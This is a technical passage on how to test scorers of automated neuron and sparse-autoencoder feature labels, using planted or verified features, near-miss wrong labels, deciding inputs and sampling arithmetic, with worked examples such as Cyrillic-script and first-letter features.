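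A sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors is not given the planted directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the planted feature with the closest direction and compute an F1 score for how well their firings agree. The best autoencoders peak at a mean F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true firings reach 0.974. A perfect description of the planted feature would therefore score only about 0.88 on average for these latents, even if the judge made no errors.

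In a real model, nobody could tell whether a low score came from the autoencoder or from a bad label. Suppose a planted "golden retriever" feature fires on 100 inputs and its parent "dog" fires on 300, including those 100. The autoencoder's latent fires on 250 of the 300, including all 100 golden retriever inputs. Measured against this latent, "golden retriever" has an F1 of 0.57 and "dog" has 0.91. "Dog" should score higher here, because the autoencoder has recovered a different feature from the one planted. The mismatch is visible when the labels are measured against the planted feature's activations, where "golden retriever" has an F1 of 1 and "dog" has 0.50. A test of the scorer should use either those activations or a correct label written for what the latent actually does.

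The recovery rate depends heavily on the planted data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, although the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they overlap, so neither benchmark gives a recovery rate for real models.

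Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models. Autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 on an automated label test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The test may be too easy, or the partly random autoencoders may still have produced latents that a short label can describe. It's impossible to tell which from the scores, because the true features of these models are unknown.

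### A test that still needs to be run

No published study seems to have scored text labels on a compiled or toy network with planted features. Chanin (2026) describes the difficulty most directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which uses planted features to check several measures of autoencoder quality but leaves out automated label scores because the planted features have no natural-language meaning. On a real autoencoder, Chanin found that these scores are repeatable, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs, but he points out that a repeatable measure can still measure the wrong thing.

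Two other papers come close. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applies autoencoders to four compiled programs, including the one that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, but to identify the parts of the circuit rather than to score text labels. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores text labels for 100 neurons of a specially designed transformer and reports a mean accuracy of 0.866. The meanings of those neurons came from training, so their correct labels are not known, and the figure cannot show whether a correct label would score higher than a nearly correct one.

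The compiled program above would be enough for a first test. A researcher would run it on many short sequences, record `frac_prevs`, and have a judge predict its value at each token from each of the four labels. Each label is a simple rule, so a few lines of code can also compute the exact predictions it implies. If another label scores higher than the correct one with the exact predictions, the problem is in the scoring formula or the sequences. If the correct label scores highest with the exact predictions but not with the judge's, the problem is in the judge's predictions.

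Strings of letters are a poor substitute for ordinary text, but Tracr's lookup tables could also hold words. Within a fixed vocabulary, a program could mark "car", "bus" and "motorcycle" as road transport and leave out "train" and "boat". A benchmark of planted directions could use sentences that people have tagged with concepts, and the tags would determine which features fire. Researchers could then control how much the directions overlap, and each feature would have a label in plain words. However, the labels would be only as accurate as the tags, which would need the same check on deciding inputs as FIND's concept functions.

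## Features in trained models verified without the score

The features people want to label are learned in training, so nobody chose their meanings. To use one as a known feature, a researcher has to establish its meaning without using the explanation score. Choosing features whose labels already score well would make the test circular, because it would exclude correct labels that receive low scores. Evidence of a feature's meaning can come from a program that searches the text or from human annotations of the data.

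### All and only the inputs the label picks out

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, set out a standard for this kind of check. They treat the meaning of a label $E$ as a set of strings, $[\![E]\!]$. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains the four years and also phrases such as "the year before 2002". The set is usually infinite, so a test uses a finite sample. The label is correct for a neuron on a test set $Q$ if

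$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!] \quad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

where $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on the string $q$. The neuron must be active on all the strings that the label picks out, and only on those. A silent neuron on "2001" is a false positive for the label, and an active one on "pizza" is a false negative.

The result depends on what $Q$ contains. Huang and colleagues' example includes "pizza" and "$5.75", which would expose a neuron that responds to food or prices. But a neuron that responds to every year would pass unless $Q$ also contained years like 1999 and 2004.

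When a label is about spelling, a short program can check whether a string matches it. Huang and colleagues used regular expressions (search patterns for text) for these labels, because GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens and often makes mistakes about individual letters. For labels about meaning, they used GPT-3.5 and checked its output by hand. More than 95% of the sentences were valid, and they removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

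### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues applied this standard to the labels that OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's own count of such neurons was just over 1,000.)

For each neuron, they built two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron is active on all of them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether that text fit the label.

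The labels had an average precision of 0.64, meaning the neurons were active on about two thirds of what their labels described, and an average recall of 0.50, meaning only half of what activated the neurons fit their labels. The average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about their neurons. However, one neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and another, labelled "days of the week", was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

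The labels' F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with their simulation scores. This is limited evidence against the simulation scores, because every neuron in the sample scored at least 0.8 and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The test is also strict, since it counts any activation above zero, however weak, while simulation gives more weight to strong activations. Some of the false negatives may therefore come from weak activations that barely affect the simulation score.

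Top-and-random sampling can also give wrong labels high scores, as in the football example. Huang and colleagues point out that a neuron active only on "2000" could get a perfect simulation score with the label "year 2000 and 2001", because random passages rarely contain "2001".

They also tested whether groups of neurons fit the labels better than single neurons. For each label, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar labels, which raised the F1 to 0.73. However, a classifier trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more neurons.

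### The causal test

A neuron can be active on years without affecting what the model does with them. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that swaps activations between two inputs, much as Gupta and colleagues did to train the InterpBench networks. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year that the model uses, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the output to 2001.

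Huang and colleagues tested labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which cover about 27% of all the neurons. They replaced the activations of many neurons at once, starting with those whose labels for the concept had the highest simulation scores. On most tasks, this changed the output about as often as replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons. Numbers were the exception, but even there, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by how closely they followed the relevant tokens had much larger effects. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

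This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the labels to edit a model, but the labels can still accurately describe when the neurons are active. An explanation score measures only the accuracy of that description, so a feature can serve as a known feature for testing a scorer without passing the causal test.

### The Arabic-script feature

Script detectors can be checked more precisely than most learned features. Unicode assigns ranges of character codes to each script, so a program can recognise an Arabic letter without interpreting the text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this in *Towards Monosemanticity* to study a latent of a sparse autoencoder they had trained on a one-layer transformer.

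Tokens complicate the check. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text, an Arabic letter takes two bytes, and the model's tokenizer may put them in separate tokens. The first byte identifies the script, but the second also occurs in letters of other scripts. Bricken and colleagues used a graded reference rule, which can handle such fragments:

$$r(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

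The rule compares the probability of a string $s$ in Arabic script with its probability in the training text as a whole. It is positive for strings more common in Arabic script.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share rose with activation strength, from about 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among those above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so the weak activations are far from random, but most of them don't fit the label. The correlation between the latent's activations and the rule, with the rule's negative values set to zero, was 0.74.

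The weak activations could come from errors in the reference rule, from an autoencoder that has not fully separated Arabic script from other things, or from the model itself. "Arabic script" is a nearly exact label for the latent's strong activations but a rough one for its whole range. Counting only activations above 5 raises the label's recall from 0.81 to 0.98, but it can also lower the precision, because Arabic tokens with weaker activations then count as inactive. A researcher using this latent in a test should therefore fix the threshold before comparing scores, and report how well the correct label fits at that threshold.

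Bricken and colleagues also found causal evidence. When they artificially activated the latent while the model was generating text, the model wrote in Arabic script.

The Unicode test identifies the script but not the language. Persian and Urdu also use Arabic letters, so "text in the Arabic language" would be a different label, and Persian passages would show which of the two fits. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, lists a latent in Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-4o-mini labelled "various forms of the Arabic script". This latent is a good candidate for a known feature, but someone would still have to check the label with the Unicode test.

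### First letters and feature absorption

David Chanin and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that latents which seem to follow rules such as "words that start with S" have exceptions, even though a program can check the first letter of a token without error. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was active on words beginning with S in general but not on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", was active there instead. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent replaces the general one on some of the words that fit the rule.

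The training objective of a sparse autoencoder encourages this. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular unit directions, $d_S$ for the first letter and $d_{\text{short}}$ for the word itself. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction has to activate both, at a strength of 1 each. It could instead give the second latent the direction

$$\frac{d_S + d_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

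and activate it alone at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$. Both solutions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second uses one active latent instead of two, and its total activation is about 1.41 instead of 2. Any training objective that penalises either quantity favours the second solution, and with it an exception in the first-letter latent.

Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. To find the exceptions, they trained linear classifiers to detect first letters in the model's activations. The classifiers still detected the S in the activations for "short", so the information was still there and the exception came from the autoencoder.

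An absorbed word turns the apparently correct label into a near miss. Suppose a latent fires on every word that starts with S except "short", and on nothing else. If "short" makes up 1% of the S-words in the test text, the label "words that start with S" has a precision of 0.99. The fully correct label is "words that start with S, except *short*", and only the occurrences of "short" distinguish the two. A scorer would be correct to rank the second label higher, as with FIND's road-transport function. Before testing the scorer, a researcher should therefore run the string test and either add the exceptions to the label or choose another latent.

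### Class names and annotated concepts

People give some parts of a network a known meaning during training. An image classifier has one output neuron for each class, and training raises the "goldfish" neuron's activation on pictures of goldfish. The class name is the neuron's correct label, and the dataset's annotations show where the concept is present.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used output neurons to rank scoring formulas, along with two other kinds of supervised feature. One comes from concept-bottleneck models. Developers train each neuron in one layer of such a model to detect a concept that people have annotated, for example the colour of a bird's wing, and the model computes its answer from these neurons. The other is the output of a linear probe,

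$$p(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where $h(x)$ is a layer's activation vector on input $x$. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on annotated examples so that $p(x)$ is high when a concept is present. The model may never use this direction, but the probe still gives a single number for every input, which is all a scorer needs.

Training a probe on labelled examples makes it likely, but not certain, that the probe detects what the labels describe. If almost all the red-winged birds in the training pictures belong to one species, a probe for red wings may have learned to recognise the species instead. Held-out pictures from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because the species and the wing colour go together there too. Testing the probe on red-winged birds of other species and on birds of that species without red wings would show which of the two it detects.

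Output neurons also misclassify some pictures, and their activations have no natural zero. The "goldfish" neuron has some activation value for every picture, so a formula that needs yes-or-no activations also needs a threshold. A poorly chosen threshold also lowers the correct label's score. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned such settings on a random 5% of the neurons and reported results on the rest.

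### The same sentence in two scripts

A label that describes a topic, such as "Olympic athletes", implies that the feature is active on text about that topic in any language or alphabet, but most tests use only English.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this claim with Serbian, which people write in either Latin or Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so a sentence can change script without changing its wording or meaning. Karne ran 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts.

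Karne selected pairs of a latent and an English sentence in which the latent was active at the last token of both the sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The two texts share neither wording nor alphabet, so a latent that responds to both is probably tracking some part of the meaning. A language model then discarded latents whose automated labels described a script, a language or particular tokens. This selection used activations and the content of the labels but no explanation scores.

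The miss rate is the share of selected pairs in which the latent is inactive on another version of the same sentence. The table shows it as a percentage for the four layers with available labels. The last column is the Cyrillic rate divided by the Latin rate.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
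| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

At layer 53, latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Some of this gap comes from how Karne chose the latents, because each had to be active on the original English sentence. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, since Karne used neither to choose the latents. Miss rates for the two scripts did not clearly differ at layer 16, but at layer 53 the 95% confidence interval for their ratio was 1.23 to 1.48.

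In one example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The label does not reflect this exception, and a scorer would need an enormous sample of ordinary web text to find it. Karne cites estimates that Serbian accounts for at most 0.27% of web pages and that about 30% of Serbian text online is in Cyrillic. Together these imply that fewer than one web page in a thousand is in Cyrillic-script Serbian, and fewer still would also be about Olympic athletes.

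Not every miss is a failure to recognise the labelled concept in another script. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found the concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, although 92% of the labels at least partly described the passages that activated the latent most. In the other cases, the latent had been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label did not mention. For example, a latent labelled "historical events" was active on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. Some of the latents were also unselective. At layer 16, they were active on 22% of unrelated English sentences.

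The study is therefore strong evidence that activations depend on script and weaker evidence about how often a correct content label fails. The selected latents are not yet features whose meaning is known. That would require checking that each latent's labelled concept is present in the sentences that activate it and absent from other sentences. The final label would also have to mention any language or script in which the latent does not activate.

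### Automated labels as ground truth

Directories like Neuronpedia contain labels for a huge number of features, but those labels need to be checked before they are treated as correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the latents of Llama-3.1-8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each new description with the Neuronpedia label, so a description that matched a wrong label could still be judged correct.

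Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that received the lowest possible grade. They attributed 43.5% of these apparent errors to poor original labels and about 27% to real mistakes by the trained model. The grader was wrong in another 11%, and in 18% the latent was active too rarely to characterise. One latent responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label mentioned technical terms and computational processes, while the trained model correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

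Li and colleagues looked only at cases of complete disagreement, where bad labels should be especially common, so the 43.5% is not an error rate for Neuronpedia as a whole. But such errors would be particularly harmful in a test of a scorer. If the researcher took the "technical terms" label as correct and the "contrasts" label as wrong, a good scorer would rate "contrasts" higher and the test would record a failure.

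Using a higher score to decide which label was right would make the test circular again. Li and colleagues found that the new descriptions had a slightly higher simulation score than the Neuronpedia labels, about 0.45 against 0.43, but they had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels. Their reading of the activating text is better evidence because they compared the label directly with what the latent does.

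### How much these features resemble ordinary ones

Features that are easy to verify are not a random sample of the features in a network. An output neuron represents a class because people named that class and trained the network to detect it, but a hidden neuron need not match any concept that people have a word for. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran some of their checks on hidden neurons, which have no class name to serve as the correct label. Results from the output layer may therefore look better than results on hidden features would.

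The features also differ in how often they are active. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, each output neuron's class makes up 0.1% of the pictures. Arabic script was about as common in Bricken and colleagues' data. Many latents in Paulo and colleagues' largest autoencoder were active at least 50 times less often, which makes it much harder to find inputs that test their labels.

Token and script detectors are also unusual because a judge can usually recognise their inputs without reading the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues showed how this can affect scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights, then labelled and scored the latents automatically. The scores were broadly similar for the trained and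 random networks, although the random ones had learned nothing from text.

Token detectors are a plausible explanation for the similar scores of random and trained transformers. Even a random transformer gives each token its own vector, and its layers pass much of that information on. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that is active on the word "the", and a label describing it that way is correct, so its high score is warranted. Heap and colleagues also measured how varied the tokens were that activated each latent. They found more variety in trained networks, especially in later layers, which suggests that training produces more abstract features that the average score does not distinguish from token detectors. This fits the explanation but does not prove that token detectors account for all of the similarity. Heap and colleagues also considered that random networks might preserve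 other sparse structure in their input, or create some.

Their result shows that a high average score can come from features that require little understanding of the text. It does not show that the scorer prefers wrong labels to correct ones. A set of known features made up of token detectors would have the same weakness, because a scorer could succeed on all of them and still fail on a feature like the "don't stop" neuron, whose activation on a word depends on the words around it.

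Researchers could use linear probes to add harder cases. Linguists have annotated collections of text in which the same word occurs with different meanings, so a researcher could train a probe for "bank" meaning a riverbank. The string test for "bank" would give a near-miss label, and every mention of a financial bank would be a deciding input.

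## Writing wrong labels that are close to the right one

When a feature's meaning is known, the researcher has the correct label but still has to write the wrong ones. In a July 2024 blog post that gave an early account of detection and fuzzing, the research group EleutherAI gave two wrong labels for a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Each changes only one part of the correct label.

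The same approach works for other features:

1. Write out the correct label in full, including the token on which the feature is active, the context it needs and any exceptions.
2. Change one part. Keep the wording and length close to the original, so that a judge has no reason to prefer one label for its style.
3. Work out what both labels predict on a large body of text, using a program or human annotations instead of the judge, and list the deciding inputs.
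4. Run the network on the deciding inputs and check that the feature mostly agrees with the correct label. (FIND's road-transport function, with its low output for "bicycle", shows why.)
5. Include enough deciding inputs in the test for the wrong label to lose on them.

The table gives one near miss for each common kind of error.

| Error | Correct label | Near-miss label | Deciding inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
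| Too broad | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | the word "stop" | "stop" in "please stop" |
| Too narrow | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" in "won't stop" |
| Sibling concept | the pronoun "they" | the pronouns "he" and "she" | every "they", "he" and "she" |
| One meaning of two | mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles | mentions of Socrates | mentions of Los Angeles |
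| Missing exception | words that start with S, except "short" | words that start with S | "short" |
| Wrong token position | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "don't" or "won't" before "stop" | both words in "don't stop" |
| Correlated topic | code in the programming language Dart | web development | a JavaScript tutorial, or a Dart program unrelated to the web |

The Dart example comes from a real mistake described in *SAEExplainer* (2026). Neuronpedia had labelled a latent for Dart code as web development instructions, and text generated from that label did not activate the latent at all. Another latent was active on the word "Hates" in film titles, but a baseline method had labelled it as third-person singular verbs.

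Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most wrong labels are either too generic or too specific. In their scheme, a label that gives only one of two meanings is too specific, and a label that leaves out a necessary context is too generic. The type of error determines which inputs distinguish the wrong label from the right one. These inputs are all inactive if the label is only too generic, and all active if it is only too specific. Sibling labels are both too generic and too specific, so the inputs that distinguish them from the right label include active and inactive ones.

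Labelling models make some of these errors more often than others. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automated labels tend to be too broad, which is a reason to include several overly broad near misses for each feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *DECODE* between labels that omit a shared context, such as a topic or tone, and labels that omit a surface pattern, such as a common word ending. Removing either kind of detail from a correct label reproduces a mistake found in real labels. FIND's corrupted subdomains can be used in the same way to write labels that omit an exception.

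Detecting a label that gives the wrong token position requires a test on single tokens. The two labels in the table fit exactly the same passages, so detection can't distinguish them. Fuzzing can, because its correctly marked examples mark "stop", which fits the correct label but not the near miss. An incorrect mark on "don't" would also separate them, since it fits only the near miss. But EleutherAI's version placed its incorrect marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens, which would rarely include that word.

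A label can also pick out the right inputs but get the activation strengths wrong. Zhang and Wang wrote such labels for 80 synthetic features with three levels of activation. Each wrong label has the same trigger as the correct one and is about as long, but swaps the high and middle levels. A scorer that uses only yes-or-no activations can't distinguish the two labels, because both predict activation on the same inputs.

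### Counting deciding inputs in an invented example

Suppose a feature is active on every Cyrillic token in a text of 100,000 tokens and on nothing else. The feature and all the counts are invented. The correct label is "Cyrillic script", and the near misses are "Russian text" and "non-Latin script".

| Tokens | Count | Feature | "Cyrillic script" | "Russian text" | "non-Latin script" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
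| Russian | 700 | active | yes | yes | yes |
| Other Cyrillic, such as Serbian or Ukrainian | 300 | active | yes | **no** | yes |
| Other non-Latin scripts | 1,000 | inactive | no | no | **yes** |
| Everything else | 98,000 | inactive | no | no | no |

The bold entries are the wrong predictions. "Russian text" has 300 deciding inputs, all active, and "non-Latin script" has 1,000, all inactive. Each near miss matches the correct label on every other token, so "Russian text" is right on 99.7% of tokens and "non-Latin script" on 99%.

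Researchers often use an easier comparison, taking the wrong label from another feature chosen at random. Chen shuffled the labels of 49 features in this way, and the average simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013. A borrowed label for the Cyrillic feature might be "sentences about dogs". This label is wrong on all 1,000 active tokens, and since every scorer tests some active tokens, almost any sample reveals the error. "Non-Latin script" is also wrong on 1,000 tokens, but they are scattered among 99,000 inactive tokens, and a scorer may test none of them.

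Borrowed labels show whether the judge uses the label at all, which is worth checking because Chen found that simple rules based on the position or number of the marks are enough to answer some fuzzing items. But a scorer that passes may still be unable to tell Cyrillic from Greek.

### Getting deciding inputs into the sample

The narrow label is easy to catch with random sampling. Three in ten active tokens are deciding inputs, so a random sample of 10 contains at least one about 97% of the time. A scorer that tests only the strongest activations can miss it, because if those are all on Russian tokens, "Russian text" gets the same score as the correct label.

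The broad label is much harder to catch with random samples. Of the 99,000 inactive tokens, 98,000 are not deciding inputs, so the probability that 50 random inactive tokens include no deciding input is

$$\left(\frac{98{,}000}{99{,}000}\right)^{50} = \left(\frac{98}{99}\right)^{50} \approx 0.60$$

In about 60% of such samples, "Cyrillic script" and "non-Latin script" lead to the same prediction on every token, so even a perfect judge has to give them equal scores, whatever the scoring formula. In another 31%, exactly one input distinguishes the two labels, and a single mistake by the judge could cancel its effect.

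EleutherAI made the same point about real features, calling randomly sampled counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Its detection test used 20 random inactive texts per feature. If the Cyrillic example used 20 inactive tokens, the chance of missing every deciding input would rise to about 82%.

A larger random sample helps, but slowly. It takes about 295 inactive tokens to bring the chance of a tie down to 5%, and most samples of that size would still contain only a few deciding inputs.

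Choosing the inactive tokens deliberately is more efficient. The researcher draws 25 of the 50 from the other non-Latin scripts and 25 from the remaining 98,000 tokens. "Non-Latin script" is now wrong on 25 tokens in every sample, which gives a perfect judge 25 chances to reveal the error. The 25 non-Latin tokens should cover several scripts, because a sample with only Chinese and Arabic would not reveal the error in "Cyrillic or Greek script".

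Such a sample no longer resembles ordinary text. It can still be used to decide which of two labels is correct, but it exaggerates how often the broad label would be wrong in practice. To estimate that rate, the researcher can weight each sampled token by the number of tokens it represents, which is 40 for the other scripts (1,000/25) and 3,920 for the rest (98,000/25).

Unicode makes the other scripts easy to find, but most features have no ready-made groups like these. Ma and colleagues look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and report that these falsify labels more effectively. EleutherAI suggested replacing words that activate the feature with synonyms that don't. For example, if replacing "stop" with "halt" makes the feature inactive, the new sentence is a deciding input for the label "negated words about stopping". The researcher has to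 run the network on each edited sentence, because the change may also affect the activations on other words.

### Wrong labels from neighbouring features

Other features in the network can supply wrong labels that nobody has to invent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined how often features share a label. The data are 722 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. (McCann gives the counts for the two models as 470 and 277 and mentions one duplicate, which does not add up to 722.)

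The features have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone belongs to 101. If $n_\ell$ of the $N$ features have the label $\ell$, the uncertainty about which feature a label refers to is on average

$$\sum_\ell \frac{n_\ell}{N} \log_2 n_\ell = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

which is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

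A shared label can still be correct. The 101 features come from many places within two models, and several may respond to plural nouns in general. But the labellers noted that some were active in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which the short label omits. For a feature limited to algebra, "plural nouns" is a ready-made broad near miss. The same collection has "plural animate nouns" and "plural inanimate nouns", which are siblings.

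McCann argues that detection cannot reveal this problem because it tests a label on one feature at a time. The proposed remedy is a discrimination score, which measures whether the label distinguishes its feature $f$ from similar features:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f, E) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big]$$

Here $E$ is the label of $f$, and $J(t, E)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that a feature with this label is active on text $t$. $t^+$ is a random text on which $f$ is active and the neighbour $g$ is not, and $t^-$ is one on which $g$ is active and $f$ is not. The set $D(f)$ contains the $k$ features with the highest Jaccard similarity to $f$, which is the IoU between two features instead of between a feature and a label. McCann estimates the cost using 8 neighbours and 4 pairs of texts for each, which makes 32 comparisons per label.

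McCann expects a label that fits both features equally well to score about 0.5. This is true if the judge's two estimates differ by chance, but if they are equal, the label scores 0 under the formula as written. McCann has not run the score on any features. Another proposal, which needs less compute, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. That would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even for a feature that the label fits exactly, so it can't identify near misses.

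The discrimination score compares one label across two neighbouring features. The same neighbours are useful in a test on a known feature, which compares two labels for that feature. A researcher can take a neighbour's label, work out what it predicts on the text, and use it as a near miss if it is wrong for the known feature. The label may also be wrong for the neighbour, but in that case the researcher has to choose the deciding inputs from the label's predictions, not the neighbour's activations.

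McCann's way of choosing neighbours and texts can leave the score undefined in two cases. In the Cyrillic example, suppose the autoencoder also has a latent for Russian text and one for all non-Latin scripts. Their Jaccard similarities to the Cyrillic latent are 0.7 and 0.5, so both are likely to be among its closest neighbours. But the Russian latent is never active without the Cyrillic one, so no $t^-$ exists, and the Cyrillic latent is never active without the non-Latin one, so no $t^+$ exists. The score is therefore undefined for the two neighbours that would supply the narrow and broad labels. A known-feature test avoids this because it needs deciding inputs on only one side.

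This method can also miss siblings. If a Greek latent and the Cyrillic latent are never active on the same token, their Jaccard similarity is zero, and the method will not select the Greek one. EleutherAI instead chose neighbours whose directions $d_i$ have a high cosine similarity, which can find siblings. Zhang and Wang examined how activations overlap in pairs of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column below shows what each overlap pattern could mean for a near-miss label.

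| Tokens on which the two latents are active | Average share of pairs | What the neighbour's label may be |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 30% | another wording of the correct label |
| One set mostly inside the other | 15% | too broad or too narrow |
| Almost no overlap | 22% | a sibling |
| Partial overlap | 33% | wrong in both directions |

The overlap pattern only suggests that two latents are siblings. When the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol read text that activated the pairs with almost no overlap, it identified siblings in both of two readings for 15.8% of the pairs. For about half, there was too little evidence to judge in at least one reading. One of the clear cases was the pair of latents for "they" and "he/she" in the first table. So someone has to read the activating text before treating a neighbour's label as a sibling.

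Some neighbours have no usable short label. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of latents that divide one concept without a clear boundary, for example by each responding to an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. The label "mathematical terms" is too broad for either latent, and only a list of words would separate them.

### When no available input separates two labels

Two labels can differ in meaning and still agree on all the text a researcher has. Glagolitic is an old Slavic script that rarely appears in web text, so a corpus may contain no tokens on which the labels "Cyrillic script" and "Cyrillic or Glagolitic script" disagree. If a random sample of 100,000 tokens contains none, the researcher can be 95% confident that such tokens make up less than about 3 in 100,000, but some may still exist.

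The next step is to type a few words in Glagolitic letters, which Unicode includes, and run the network on them. If the feature is inactive on these words, the longer label is wrong but close to the right one, and the researcher knows which inputs distinguish the two. If the feature is active, the longer label fits better, and the label assumed to be correct was too narrow.

For some pairs, no such input can exist. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so "tokens after position 500" and "tokens from position 501 to 1,024" lead to the same prediction on every input the model can process. Because these are two wordings of one label, either may serve as the correct label, and a tie between them is not a failure of the scorer.

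The same rule applies within a narrower scope if the researcher states the scope in advance. In a test limited to English text, "English names of weekdays" and "names of weekdays in any language" count as the same label if the text contains no foreign weekday names. The result then doesn't apply to French. If the test is supposed to cover French but no French text is available, the pair is undecided, and the researcher should leave it out instead of calling either label wrong.

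Equivalent wordings are still worth scoring, because the difference between their scores shows how much wording alone can change a score. If two wordings of "Cyrillic script" differ by 0.03, a score for "Cyrillic script" that is 0.02 higher than the score for "non-Latin script" is weak evidence that the scorer can tell the two labels apart.

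## Testing the scoring formula by adding and removing labels

Some scoring formulas give deciding inputs so little weight that two labels can score almost the same even when the sample contains many of those inputs. To test the formula alone, a researcher can take the concept vector $c$ from annotations, so that the judge's mistakes don't affect the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng did this with class neurons and probes as known features. Instead of writing near-miss labels, they altered the correct vector at random and checked whether the score fell.

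### Deleting half the marks or doubling them

Call each 1 in the correct vector $c^*$ a mark, and suppose that $K$ of the $N$ inputs have one. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by deleting each mark with probability one half:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i^* & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad. It keeps every mark and adds new ones at random:

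$$c_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i^* = 1 \\ 1 \text{ with probability } \frac{K}{N-K}, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{if } c_i^* = 0 \end{cases}$$

There are $N-K$ unmarked inputs, so the test adds $K$ marks on average and doubles the total. For each feature, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng computed the change in score,

$$\Delta s = s(a, c^{\pm}) - s(a, c^*)$$

after rescaling every formula to run from 0 to 1. (For correlation, this halves the changes.) The result of a test is the share of features on which the score falls by more than 0.001. A formula passes if this share is above 90% in both tests.

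They motivate the tests with a hypothetical neuron that is active only on pictures of pets. The test pictures include two dogs, a cat and three animals that are not pets.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pet" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "animal" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

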